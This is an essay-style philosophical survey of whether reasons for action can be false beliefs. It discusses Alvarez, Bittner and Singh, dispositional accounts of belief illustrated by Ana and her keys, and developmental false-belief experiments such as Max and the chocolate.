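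Alvarez has a further objection to treating Othello's believing as his reason for killing Desdemona. Othello despairs when he discovers Iago's deceit, because what had seemed to him to demand her death was false. But it is still true that he believed it, so if he had acted on his believing, he would have made no mistake about his reason, and his despair would be puzzling.

Singh objects to disjunctive views with a case about a reason for believing something. Rodrigo's aunt is due to land at 5 pm, so he concludes that she will be ready to be picked up at about 5:30. A few seconds later the airline delays her flight by an hour, but Rodrigo has stopped checking. On a disjunctive view, his reason has changed from a fact about the timetable to something about his own mind. Singh finds this implausible, because nothing in Rodrigo has changed and he would say his reason is the same. Singh infers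 that the reasons for which people act or believe things cannot change unless something changes in their minds.

A defender of the disjunctive view could reply that people often lose things without noticing. When the flight is delayed, Rodrigo also stops knowing when his aunt will land, though it feels the same to him. The two sides disagree about whether reasons are like knowledge in this way. But Singh's case does show that the timetable's staying the same doesn't explain why Rodrigo continued to expect his aunt at half past five.

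### Apparent reasons

Alvarez rejects the move from step 1 to step 2. Even if Sally's reason is not that a bear is chasing her, it doesn't follow that her reason is that she believes one is, because she may have no reason at all. Sally has an *apparent reason*, something false that she takes to be a fact and treats as a reason.

The term "apparent reason" comes from Derek Parfit, who used it for cases in which a person has a belief whose truth would give her a reason. Sally's belief is like this, since a bear would be a good reason to run. Alvarez uses the term more broadly, to include Othello, who was wrong about Desdemona and should not have killed her even if his belief had been true. In earlier work, Parfit imagined jumping into a canal because he falsely believed that his hotel was on fire. He said that his belief provided a motivating reason, though he had no normative reason to jump.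 Stout objects that Parfit did not explain why we should think that a reason motivated him, since he might only have thought that one did.

An obvious objection is that Sally had a *bad* reason, which is not the same as having none. John Turri makes a similar point about reasons for belief, comparing a bad reason to a defective knife, which is still a knife. Alvarez replies with the story of Martin Lang, who in 2005 paid £100,000 for a supposed Chagall that a committee in Paris declared a forgery in 2014. In Alvarez's view, a falsehood is not a reason at all, so it is no more a bad reason than the forgery is a bad Chagall.

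Alvarez also compares reasons with evidence. Suppose the police arrest a man on the ground that a witness saw him near the scene of a crime, but the witness actually saw somebody else. If this was all they had, the police have no evidence against him. They could hardly tell a prosecutor that they have weak evidence. She thinks it would be true to say that they arrested him "on no evidence", but misleading, because people also say that when the police pick someone at random.

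The comparison helps explain why it sounds wrong to say that Sally ran for no reason. We would normally take this to mean that she ran on a whim. Singh thinks the claim sounds wrong because it is false. He imagines Alice, who takes allergy medicine because she thinks, without good grounds, that she is having an allergic reaction. He says Alice clearly takes the medicine for a reason, and that her reason is the false proposition that she is having a reaction.

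Singh contrasts Alice with Koah, who meets a mountain lion, knows that mountain lions are dangerous, and decides for that reason to fight it. Koah's reason is a fact, but it doesn't count in favour of fighting. In her 2010 book, Alvarez defended her view with the example of stabbing someone because one dislikes his shoes. She said the dislike is no reason to stab him, rather than a bad reason. Singh points out that the dislike is real. If it isn't a reason merely because it doesn't support the stabbing, then Koah has no reason either, and nobody ever acts for a bad reason.

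This is a good objection to the example of the shoes, but Alvarez can drop that example and rely on the difference between truth and falsehood. Singh says it would be arbitrary to count Koah as acting for a reason but not Alice. The comparison with evidence suggests otherwise, since a true but weak piece of evidence is still evidence, and a false one is not. Ordinary use of the word "reason" seems to support both sides. We count Alice's imagined reaction as her reason when we ask what she was thinking, but not when we ask what counted in favor of taking the medicine.

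Singh himself thinks reasons of this kind are propositions, which can be true or false. A proposition is Alice's reason if she represents it as counting in favour of taking the medicine, and if her doing so explains, "in the right way", why she takes it. Singh can allow her reason to be false because, on his view, something in her mind explains what she does.

### Being guided by a fact

Some philosophers, including McDowell, John Hyman and Timothy Williamson, think that even a true belief is not always enough for acting on a fact. On their view, to act for the reason that a bear is chasing her, Sally would have to *know* that one is.

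We can extend one of Stout's variations on the story to show why. Sally, who is suggestible, has just watched a film about someone being chased by a bear. Walking in the English countryside, she feels the hair rise on the back of her neck, decides that a bear is after her, and runs. If we add that, by coincidence, a bear has escaped from a private zoo and really is chasing her, her belief is true, but she would have run even if the bear had stayed in its cage. It seems wrong to say that she is running in response to the bear. Hyman would say that the fact that a bear is chasing her does not guide her, and McDowell that she is not responding rationally to it.

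Dustin Locke argued in 2015 that a person can be guided by a fact without knowing it. He used a well-known case in which a man drives through countryside full of façades that look like barns from the road. The man happens to look at a real barn. Most philosophers agree that he does not know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke thinks the man could still drive towards the barn guided by the fact that there is a barn there.

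Locke's judgment about the driver is plausible, and we can accept it while denying that the escaped bear guides Sally. The driver believes that there is a barn because he sees one, whereas the bear played no part in Sally's belief. Perhaps acting on a fact requires the right connection between the fact and the belief, but not knowledge.

Either way, there are more actions that facts alone cannot explain than it first appeared. One is Sally's running from a real bear when her belief that it is there is true only by luck. Bittner probably has to agree, since he requires people to be aware of what they respond to, and it would be strange to call Sally aware of the bear.

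### The noise in the undergrowth

People who make mistakes have usually responded to something real. Stout suggests that when there is no bear, Sally's reason for running may be that there was a noise in the undergrowth, which is evidence of a bear. Sally might even say that she doesn't care whether there is a bear, because a noise like that is a good enough reason to run. Stout also mentions that her reason could be the more general truth that one should run away from bears that are chasing one. This would still be true in a forest without a bear, although it would be a bad reason to run there.

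The suggestion about the noise appeals to anyone who wants reasons to be facts about the world. It gives Sally a reason other than her belief, and it can cover many other mistakes. For example, Othello had heard what Iago said, and the chess player had seen where the bishop stood.

But it does not cover every mistake. On her walk in the English countryside, Sally heard no noise, and the film was no evidence that a bear was nearby. She might cite the hair rising on the back of her neck, but it is doubtful that she was responding to it rather than just feeling it as she became afraid. People also act on things they have misremembered or assumed, when nothing in their surroundings suggests them.

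Even when there is a noise, it explains Sally's running only if we know what she took it to be. Suppose another walker hears the same noise, takes it for a deer, and gets out her camera. A difference in how they are disposed to respond to such noises may not explain why they act differently, since Sally might well have reached for her own camera if she had thought it was a deer. The natural way to describe the difference between the two walkers is to say that Sally thought the noise was a bear.

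### Henry and the storm

Bittner does not use the noise to avoid the problem. His own example is Henry, who takes shelter because he thinks a thunderstorm is coming, but no storm comes. According to Pippin's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bittner accepts that Henry, strictly speaking, acted for no reason. Willaschek reports that Bittner says the same about the chess player whose rook was safe.

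This follows from Bittner's account of reasons, since there was no approaching storm for Henry to respond to. So Bittner, like Alvarez, accepts step 1 but denies that step 2 follows from it.

Bittner then has to say how Henry differs from someone who wanders into a barn on a whim, since both act for no reason. He answers that Henry's action is a "truncated version of asking for shelter with a thunderstorm coming". The idea seems to be that we should start with the successful case, in which a storm is coming and someone responds to it, and understand Henry's action as the same thing without the storm.

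We can explain what a defective thing is by comparing it with a complete one, but the comparison doesn't explain why it is defective. We understand a half-built bridge as part of a bridge, rather than as a peculiar kind of pier. McDowell similarly treats merely seeming to see a bear as a failure to see one. To explain why the bridge stops in the middle of the river, we need to know about the builders or the money, not just that the other half is missing.

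Pippin finds Bittner's answer implausible for a related reason. He agrees that philosophers should be wary of making every reason psychological, but thinks Bittner is too cautious. In some cases, he argues, we need to be able to say that Henry's beliefs and his sensitivity to possible rain best explain what he did. Bittner has already admitted that we must look "inside" an agent to determine what counts as a reason for him. If we do that to find out why storms matter to Henry, it seems odd to ignore his belief that one was coming.

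Bittner must also explain which complete action Henry's is a truncated version of. People take shelter from thunderstorms, but also from hailstorms, angry bulls and debt collectors, and none of these was coming that afternoon. The weather therefore doesn't make Henry's action a truncated case of sheltering from a thunderstorm rather than of hiding from a debt collector. Nor does his walking to the door and asking to come in, since he might have done the same in either case. The obvious explanation is that he thought a thunderstorm was coming, so Bittner seems to need Henry's belief even to say what was missing.

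Bittner could try to answer by telling more of Henry's history. Perhaps Henry heard a rumble from a quarry, looked up at a dark sky and hurried to the nearest farmhouse. Nobody had mentioned debts or bulls. This history makes it reasonable to connect his action with storms, and it includes only things that happened. But, as with the noise in the undergrowth, it explains what Henry did only if we add that he took the rumble for thunder.

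We also have to explain why Henry leaves. Suppose the farmer tells him the noise came from the quarry and that the sky always looks like that in March. Henry thanks him and walks on. No storm was coming before or after the farmer spoke, so a change in the weather cannot explain why Henry leaves. Bittner could say that Henry is responding to what the farmer told him, but Henry's response makes sense only if he had been expecting a storm and has stopped expecting one. If he had been hiding from a debt collector, the news about the quarry would not have made him leave.

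### The reason and the explanation

It helps to distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory reasons. If a reason can be false, Henry's motivating reason may be that a storm was coming. If it can't, he had only an apparent reason. On both views, the explanatory reason for what he did is that he *believed* a storm was coming, not that one was.

Alvarez makes this distinction central to her account, and it gives her an advantage over Bittner. She agrees with him that Henry had no reason to take shelter, but she can add that he did so because he believed a storm was coming. This explanation shows that his action was reasonable from his own point of view, as citing a reason would have done if he had had one. She can also distinguish it from explaining a bridge's collapse by a structural flaw, because Henry treated the supposed storm as a reason, while the bridge had no reason to collapse,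 real or apparent.

Once we separate the two kinds of reason, the argument from false belief is a much weaker argument for psychologism. Even if explaining why Sally runs always requires a fact about her mind, it does not follow that this fact is ever her reason for running, since she is running from what she takes to be a bear and not from her belief.

Part of the remaining disagreement may be about words. Dancy and Alvarez agree about what Henry thought and did, but Dancy says that he acted for a false reason and Alvarez says that he acted for an apparent reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the choice could still matter if we use a single notion of a reason both to justify actions and to explain them. *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag 2024) cites a suggestion by Cunningham (2022) that even the larger dispute between psychologism and its opponents might be merely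 verbal.

Freitag thinks that there is a real issue, and that psychologism is right. In one example, Mary says, "I go to London because John is there." Julie told her this after seeing a man on Piccadilly, but the man turns out to have been Jim, who looks just like John. Freitag points out that Mary will then unpack, rather than carry on packing while she looks for another explanation of why she is going. By contrast, if Mary had said that she was going because certain neurons had fired, and then learned that they had not, she would still intend to go and would want a different explanation. Freitag concludes that in giving her reason, Mary is expressing the belief on which her intention rests, rather than offering a theory about what explains her trip, and that this belief is her reason.

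The example shows that Mary's intention depends on her belief. The intention weakens as she becomes less sure that Julie saw John, and returns if a more careful friend confirms that he is in London. Freitag's opponents can accept this. They can say that Mary must believe that John is in London for his being there to be her reason, and that she would naturally drop the plan if she lost that belief. To get from this dependence to psychologism, Freitag also assumes that the reason Mary gives is whatever the word "because" connects with her intention. A critic who thinks that her reason is what she believes has little cause to accept this assumption.

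A more substantial question is what explains an action when the agent is not mistaken. If Henry's belief explains why he sheltered from a storm that never came, we might expect a similar belief to explain why his neighbour sheltered from a real one. Neither would have sheltered without the belief, and both would leave shelter if the farmer persuaded them that the sky was about to clear. This argument applies Williams's principle to explanations, as he intended, rather than to reasons.

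The real storm may still be part of the explanation. Stout points out that even a defender of psychologism such as Smith presumably accepts that a real bear can explain why Sally *believes* a bear is chasing her, and he asks why it should not also explain her running. The bear can explain her running by explaining her belief, so there is no need to choose between the bear and the belief. When there is no bear, something else explains her belief, such as a noise or a film.

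A fact can also explain details of an action that a belief held at the start cannot. If a real bear cuts Sally off on the left, she will swerve right, and the bear's movements help explain her route. Bittner's account works best for actions like this, in which a person keeps adjusting to what is in front of her. But at each turn she has to notice where the bear is, and if she mistakes a shadow for it, she will swerve just as sharply.

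Bittner could explain what Henry did without changing anything he says about reasons. He already lists belief and expectation among the qualities of an agent that determine which facts the agent responds to. He could add that, when the expected fact is missing, such a quality can explain an action done for no reason. On this view, Henry had no reason to take shelter but did so because he expected a storm. But this explanation does without beliefs only if someone can say what it is to expect a storm without appealing to belief, as Turner hopes to do by widening the notion of a disposition.

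## Whether dispositions can replace false beliefs

Turner thinks that a wider notion of disposition can explain mistakes like Henry's, when he took shelter from a storm that never came. He takes this to suggest that the usual model "serves to divide the category of dispositions in an arbitrary or culturally specific way". People have many tendencies, and on this view only custom sets some of them apart as beliefs.

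These claims are separate. Dispositions might explain errors perfectly well even if there is a real difference between beliefs and other dispositions.

### Turtles on the road

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. If there is a lit road behind the beach, they may crawl towards the road. We can explain this by a tendency that suits dark beaches but not lit ones, without supposing that the hatchlings falsely believe the road is the sea.

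Turner's proposal could be extended to human error, though this goes further than his own summary of it. Acting on what we call a false belief would then be acting on a disposition in circumstances that don't suit it. Suppose again that Henry heard a rumble from a quarry under a dark sky. He is disposed to head for the nearest house when he hears a rumble like that, and on most days this keeps him dry. The noise, the sky and the tendency that explain his action all existed.

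This reconstruction has an advantage over Bittner's own answer. Bittner called Henry's action a truncated version of sheltering from a real storm, and then had to say which complete action it was a version of. If the same disposition explains Henry's action whether or not a storm is coming, the explanation doesn't have to compare it with something he did not do. The explanation also has the same form in both cases, as Williams thought it should.

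The difficulties begin with mistakes that affect many things a person does. Ana's keys are on a hook in the hall, but she takes them to be in the drawer. She may have put them there last night, before her flatmate moved them, or the flatmate may have told her they were there, or she may have read it in a note. In each case, she looks in the drawer when she is going out, keeps an eye on it while a plumber is in the flat, sends a friend there to fetch the keys, and answers "the drawer" if anyone asks where they are.

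If we explain all this with separate dispositions, we need one that leads from putting the keys away to looking in the drawer, one from hearing the flatmate to looking in the drawer, one from hearing the flatmate to guarding the drawer, and so on. Three sources and four behaviours require 3 × 4 = 12 links. If each source instead puts Ana into the same state, which leads to all four behaviours, we need only 3 + 4 = 7. The difference grows as we add sources or behaviours.

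| | Links with separate dispositions | Links with one shared state |
|---|---|---|
| **Three sources, four behaviours** | 12 | 7 |
| **Four sources, four behaviours** | 16 | 8 |
| **Four sources, five behaviours** | 20 | 9 |

In the turtles' case there is one source and one behaviour, so a state between them would require two links when one is enough. This may be why we can explain what the turtles do without feeling that we have left out a belief.

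Suppose the flatmate says, "I moved them to the hook." Ana stops looking in the drawer and watching it, sends her friend to the hall, and answers "the hook". If her dispositions were separate, the remark would have to change each of them, and we would need to explain why they always change together. If she has one state, the remark only has to change that state. The change would also affect things she has never done before. If she were about to sell the chest of drawers, she would no longer think of taking her keys out first.

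Turner could accept all of this, since a disposition can have several triggers and several results. But a list of separate dispositions looks like a poor substitute for Ana's false belief. A good substitute would be something that any of the three sources could produce, that accounted for all four behaviours, and that one remark could change.

### Counting links

Psychologists call a variable between observed causes and observed effects an *intervening variable*. Neal Miller, an American psychologist who worked on learning and motivation, argued for such variables in a 1959 chapter, using the example of thirst. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by depriving it of water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can measure its thirst by how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking. Connecting each cause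 directly to each effect takes nine links, but connecting them all through thirst takes only six. Learning theorists used the word "drive" in much the same way. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes drive as a variable between the stated number of hours an experimenter deprives an animal of food or water and the animal's measured behaviour.

Andrew Whiten, a psychologist at St Andrews, applied the idea to apes and infants who may be reading the minds of others. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, Whiten (1996) points out that an ape can observe only what others do and the situation they are in, so if it reads minds, it must do so by reading behaviour in some special way. Hoffman (2003) summarises his account of what makes it special in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*. Some explanation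 without mental states is always available, but when the connections between situations and behaviour become complicated enough, it is more economical to treat mental states as intervening variables.

Miller's variable is part of a scientist's theory about a rat, whereas Whiten's is part of how one ape keeps track of another. Either variable may be economical for whoever uses it, but that does not show that there is a single corresponding state inside the animal it describes. A friend of Ana's might find it convenient to remember only that she takes the keys to be in the drawer, even if twelve separate mechanisms produced her behaviour.

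In *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck makes a related point about statistical criteria for choosing between models, which weigh a model's fit to the data against its complexity. These criteria help explain the advantages of a model with intervening variables, but they do not provide a way to test for those variables.

It is also unclear what to count when judging which explanation is simpler. The shared-state explanation has fewer links, but it adds a state that nobody has observed. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the same disagreement about chimpanzees. Those who think chimpanzees read minds say that their hypothesis is simpler because it unifies behaviours that would otherwise each need a rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk say that theirs is simpler because it doesn't require chimpanzees to attribute mental states, and that their opponents need rules about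 behaviour too. They have a point, since Ana's shared state is useless to an observer who does not know its causes or effects.

The two kinds of explanation can make different predictions. *Black box inference* (1998) sets out an empirical procedure for comparing models with and without intervening variables, and applies it to an experiment on conditioning and to the debate over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. A simple test along these lines would compare how strongly each of Ana's sources affects each of her behaviours.

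Suppose that Ana looks in the drawer nine times out of ten after reading a note, but only six times out of ten after hearing the same thing from her careless flatmate. Suppose also that the sources affect her only by putting her into a shared state, which can be stronger or weaker, and that a stronger state makes each of the four behaviours more likely. Then she should also be more likely to guard the drawer, send a friend there and answer "the drawer" after reading the note than after hearing from her flatmate. If she were more likely to guard it after hearing from her flatmate, one shared state of this kind could not fully explain her behaviour. Twelve separate dispositions are compatible with either result, so if the note had the stronger effect on all four behaviours, that would be evidence for the shared state.

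Ana's case is a thought experiment, and real people may not fit it so neatly. *Belief and Knowledge* treats semantic memory, which is for facts, and episodic memory, which is for events in one's own life, as distinct kinds of belief that depend on partly separate brain networks. Ana's memory of putting her keys away may therefore be quite a different state from her memory of what the flatmate told her.

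This does not undermine the example, because the shared state is neither of these memories. After the flatmate says he has moved the keys, Ana still correctly remembers putting them in the drawer, but she has changed her mind about where they are now. Still, we should not infer from the diagram that everything to do with the keys is in one place in her head.

### What Ana wants

So far Ana has wanted her keys and has been honest about where they are. But she may act differently while still taking them to be in the drawer. If a burglar asks her, she may say she left them at the office. If she hopes to miss a party, she may not look for them. If she wants somebody to steal her car so she can claim the insurance, she may leave the plumber alone with the drawer.

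This is an old objection to treating beliefs as dispositions to behave. Roderick Chisholm made it in *Perceiving* (1957), and Peter Geach made much the same point in *Mental Acts* (1957). *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives a version of Chisholm's argument in which Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to pick her up only if he wants to and is not too confused about how to get there.

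In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) call this the *argument from interactive function*. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank from it, fully believing it would kill him. Bennett (1991) applies the point to animals in *How to read minds in behavior*, arguing that their behavior shows what they want only if we know what they think, and vice versa.

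This matters for Turner because Ana's disposition is hard to state without mental terms. "When she is about to go out, she goes to the drawer" is false if she hopes to miss the party. We could add "if she wants her keys", but that mentions a desire, and the dispositional definition of desire mentions belief.

A longer list of dispositions does not help much either. Suppose Ana might take her keys to be in any of five places, and might want to fetch them, protect them, lend them to someone or hide where they are. We would need 5 × 4 = 20 dispositions to cover every combination. If we know how Ana's actions depend on where she takes the keys to be and what she wants, we only have to find out which of the five places she has in mind and which of the four things she wants. The belief-desire model had the same advantage in predicting who would take an umbrella.

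Functionalists, who identify a belief by its causal role, can avoid the circle between belief and desire by defining all mental states together, partly by how they affect each other. Ana's belief and desire are then whatever states jointly lead her from reading the note to opening the drawer, through their connections with all her other states. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* quotes Sydney Shoemaker, who wanted such definitions to contain no mental terms.

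If this works, Turner could state Ana's dispositions without the words "belief" and "desire". But his account would still include one state that changes with evidence about where the keys are and another that determines what she does about it, and he would need both to explain why she opens the drawer. His account would therefore be very close to the belief-desire model.

### Ryle's skater and Joe's beer

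Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who did most to popularize dispositional accounts of the mind, thought that a belief was a tendency to do many different things. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he describes someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person will say so and object when others deny it, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Philosophers call this a *multi-track* disposition, unlike salt's tendency to dissolve, which shows itself in only one way.

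Ryle's idea fits the example of the keys well. Ana's four behaviours can all be ways in which one disposition shows itself, so they need not come from four dispositions. The idea answers Chisholm and Geach less well. A skater who wanted to fall through the ice would head straight for the thinnest part, and we would recognise this as another way of believing that the ice was thin only if we knew what he wanted.

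The objection is very damaging if Ryle was, as many philosophers think, a behaviourist who hoped to replace talk about the mind with talk about behaviour. Owens (2014) argues that he was not, and develops a view rooted in Ryle's work on which having a belief, a desire or a character trait is just having certain dispositions to act, think and feel. A strict behaviourist would have been unlikely to choose Ryle's examples of shuddering and dwelling on possible disasters.

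Eric Schwitzgebel defends a similar view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. He concedes to Chisholm that we cannot replace all talk about beliefs with talk about behaviour, but says he never meant to. He wants to know when we can properly say that a person believes something, and he sees no harm in mentioning the person's other beliefs and desires in the answer. On his account, to believe something is to fit its *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with that belief, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own.

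Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his guests that there isn't any. Schwitzgebel thinks that Joe's lie does not count against his having the belief, because it is an *excused* departure from the stereotype. The same goes for what Ana tells the burglar. Some of the tendencies depend less on what people want. However Joe feels about sharing his beer, he will probably be surprised to find the fridge empty, and so will Ana if she opens the drawer.

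We then need to know which departures to excuse. Schwitzgebel considers the idea that an excused departure does not spread to other situations. Once the burglar has gone, Ana will send her friend to the drawer as before. If she sent her friend to the hall, and was not surprised to find the drawer empty, we would begin to doubt that she had ever taken the keys to be in the drawer. This is a sensible test, but Schwitzgebel does not think it amounts to a rule, because we already allow exceptions that leave the general pattern intact. He thinks people rely on practised judgement here, as scientists do when they decide whether an exception refutes a generalisation.

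Moore and Botterill object that the beer is a misleading example. It suggests a stereotype only because so many people like beer and offer it to their guests. Someone who abhorred alcohol might respond to the same discovery by throwing the bottles out or moving house. People respond even more variously to coming to believe that it is half past six in the morning. Someone who wants a rest will pull up the duvet, while someone with a train to catch will jump out of bed. And the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any typical effects on behaviour, except that people who hold it will say so if asked, if they feel like being informative.

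Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel gets the order of explanation backwards. They compare his account to specifying the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport, and treating a traveller's limp as an exception. The distance helps to explain all the journey times. Similarly, they think beliefs help to cause behaviour, which is why behaviour is evidence of what people believe.

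The comparison is a good objection to anyone who defines a belief by its usual effects. Schwitzgebel can reply that he only wanted to describe when it is right to attribute a belief. But he also says that once we know all of a person's dispositions, there are no further facts to report, and Ana's case makes this hard to accept. We would learn from a complete list of her dispositions that all four behaviours changed when the flatmate spoke, but we could reasonably ask *why* they changed together. The answer may be messy and may differ from person to person, just as two things can be fragile because of different molecular structures, but there is still something to find out.

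### Whether the line is arbitrary

Suppose Ana has kept her keys in the drawer for ten years. Last night she hung them on the hook, and she remembers doing so. In the morning, half asleep, she opens the drawer. If her flatmate asks where her keys are, she says, "On the hook, I know," and if a friend has come to fetch them, she sends him to the hook, but she may open the drawer again tomorrow.

We have good grounds for calling this a habit rather than a false belief. The habit affects one thing she does, and telling her where the keys are does not get rid of it. Her mistake in the original example affected everything she did about the keys, and one remark was enough to correct it. This difference would exist even if nobody had a word for it, which is a problem for Turner's suggestion that the usual distinction is arbitrary.

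Turner's suggestion seems more plausible in cases that are harder to classify. Moore and Botterill discuss Ben, who receives an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route, but sets off for the bridge as usual the next morning. They suggest that Ben's old belief that the bridge is his best route may still control what he does, or that he may be acting from habit while failing to access what he has just learnt. We cannot tell which explanation is right from his driving to the bridge.

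Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine is harder still. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she admits it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no simple fact about what she really believes. We can describe how she is disposed to speak, act and feel on different occasions, and which of these matters most depends on why we are asking.

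Moore and Botterill reply that believers in inner representations can also explain such cases. A person may be unable to access a stored representation at the moment, or may have two that conflict. They accept that there is often no clear answer about what someone believes overall, but they think we can explain why by looking at what the person has stored and which parts of the mind can use it.

On either view, the boundary between beliefs and other dispositions is vague, and where people place it may depend partly on their interests. Clear cases on either side can still differ. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, and people in different countries disagree, but Everest is clearly a mountain. Ana's original mistake and her half-asleep reaching are clear cases of a false belief and a habit, respectively. Turner would need to show that even these two cases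 differ only by custom.

### What kind of thing a belief would be

One can take Turner's worry seriously without giving up beliefs. According to *How Beliefs are like Colors*, to believe something is to live in a pattern that an actual person who attributes beliefs identifies with taking the world to be some way. The pattern includes tendencies to act, react, think and feel. The dissertation distinguishes beliefs in this everyday sense from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs.

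On this view beliefs are real, but only in a thin sense. Ana does believe that her keys are in the drawer, even if scientists find no separate item in her brain that corresponds to this belief. Which patterns people pick out depends partly on the people, just as which surfaces look the same colour depends partly on human eyes. But whether Ana fits a given pattern does not depend on people in the same way. So different societies might pick out different patterns, which would make beliefs "culturally specific" but not arbitrary.

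The example of the keys requires no more than this about the *form* of Ana's belief. Moore and Botterill, who do believe in inner representations, warn against imagining a sentence written in her head, "The keys are in the drawer," which the flatmate's remark crosses out. They think that some beliefs are more like maps or images, and that others concern how things smell or taste. Ana might have something like a map of her flat with the keys marked on it, which could guide her hand and which she could consult to answer a question.

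Ana might even have something simpler than a belief. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly describe a state they call *registration*, which relates a person to an object and, roughly, to the place where she last came across it. In the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, they argue that registration is an intervening variable in Whiten's sense, and a critic replies that an observer could track it from outward cues alone. Registration could explain why Ana looks in the drawer after putting her keys there, but not why she looks there after reading a note, since she might never have come across the keys in the drawer. The variety of her sources of information therefore matters as much to the argument as the variety of her behaviour.

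Whether her state is a distinct thing is harder to settle. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that the psychologist Clark Hull had spoken of "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as if they were much the same. They wanted to separate terms that only summarise how observed things are related from terms for things that are supposed to exist in their own right. A country's rate of inflation is an example of the first kind. It has many causes and effects, and economists would find it hard to do without it, but nobody thinks it is an object with a location.

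The way Ana's behaviour changes gives us some reason to think that her belief is more than an observer's summary. A single remark from the flatmate affects what she does with her hands, what she tells her friend and what she would do about selling the furniture. Something in her must have changed to make this possible. But the change could involve many parts of her brain, and those parts could also be involved in her other beliefs. In that case, Stout and Hunter's argument that we cannot count beliefs as we count chairs would not be affected.

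Turner can therefore still explain Ana's mistake by a disposition, provided that various sources can produce it, it works together with whatever she wants, and new information can correct it. He can also deny that the disposition is a dubious mental entity. But a disposition like this that is wrong about the keys is what people ordinarily call a false belief. Turner would have explained what false beliefs are, and Bittner could use his account to explain why Henry took shelter, but neither would have shown that Henry had no false belief.

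## How children, adults and different cultures explain action

Turner's suggestion that the belief-desire model belongs to one culture is partly a claim about how people explain actions, so psychologists and anthropologists can investigate it. Their studies can't show what actually explains an action, because people can agree on an explanation and all be wrong. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not say correctly what keeps it upright. Whether the belief-desire model is true doesn't depend on how many people would explain why Henry took shelter by citing his belief that a storm was coming.

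The evidence still matters for Bittner's argument, because he appeals to how people ordinarily talk about reasons. If people normally explain actions by citing facts, and mention beliefs only when someone has made a mistake, he is at least right about ordinary practice.

### Max and the chocolate

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the experiment behind most of this research, now called the *false-belief task*. A child follows a story in which a boy named Max puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Max will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The correct answer is the drawer, because Max doesn't know about the move.

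The story has to involve a mistake. If Max had seen his mother move the chocolate, a child could predict where he would look by knowing where the chocolate was, without considering what Max believed.

Wimmer and Perner acted out two such stories for children aged 3 to 9. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both stories, but 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did. Forgetting does not explain most of the errors, since 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object was at first in only about 20% of cases.

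Many researchers have repeated the task, and others have changed the story. In one version, a child finds candles in a Smarties packet and then has to say what someone who has not opened it will think is inside. According to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, a meta-analysis of 178 studies found that preschool children go from below chance to above chance on false-belief tasks. A child who guessed between the drawer and the cupboard would be right half the time, but younger children do worse because they consistently choose the cupboard, where the chocolate really is.

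Children may be able to pass the task without understanding belief. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments that added a third box. Max leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one is never used. Half the time, young children said Max would look in the blue box, and half the time they said the red one. They seem to have realised that Max would go to the wrong box, but not which one. With only two boxes, a child who thinks "Max didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" will answer correctly without knowing what Max believes.

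Some 4- and 5-year-olds also give wrong answers when Max *does* see his mother move the chocolate. On one interpretation, children don't understand beliefs until after they are six. But this question is so easy that some children may suspect a trick.

### Explaining Max by the facts

Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think that 3-year-olds who choose the cupboard are explaining actions in a sensible way that fails in this case. It would be good for Max to have his chocolate, and the chocolate is in the cupboard, so he should go there. The children expect him to do what he has good reason to do. This is a *teleological explanation*, which gives the facts that make an action the thing to do, without mentioning the agent's mind.

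Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, give the example of someone who goes to a cafeteria. It is desirable for her to eat, and there is food in the cafeteria. Together these facts are her reason for going. If the cafeteria turns out to be closed, she was wrong to think she had a good reason.

Bittner says much the same about Henry and the storm. But in Perner and Roessler's theory, the child thinks that Max *should* go to the cupboard. If they are right, young children agree with Bittner that reasons are found in the world, but not that reasons are merely invitations.

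Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, compare three explanations of why a man takes an umbrella:

1. He takes it in order to stay dry.
2. He takes it because he wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep him dry.
3. He takes it because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it.

Developmental psychologists often treat a person's goal as something in his mind. On this view, "in order to stay dry" is short for an explanation that cites his desire and belief. Roessler and Perner think that a young child can understand "in order to stay dry" by thinking about rain and umbrellas rather than about desires and beliefs.

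They apply this idea to an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light by pressing the switch with her head. The children tended to copy her unless her hands were holding a blanket around herself. If her hands were free, the child could assume that pressing with the head was the proper way to work the light. Full hands gave her a reason to use her head that does not apply to a child whose hands are free. The child does not need to think about the adult's beliefs in either case.

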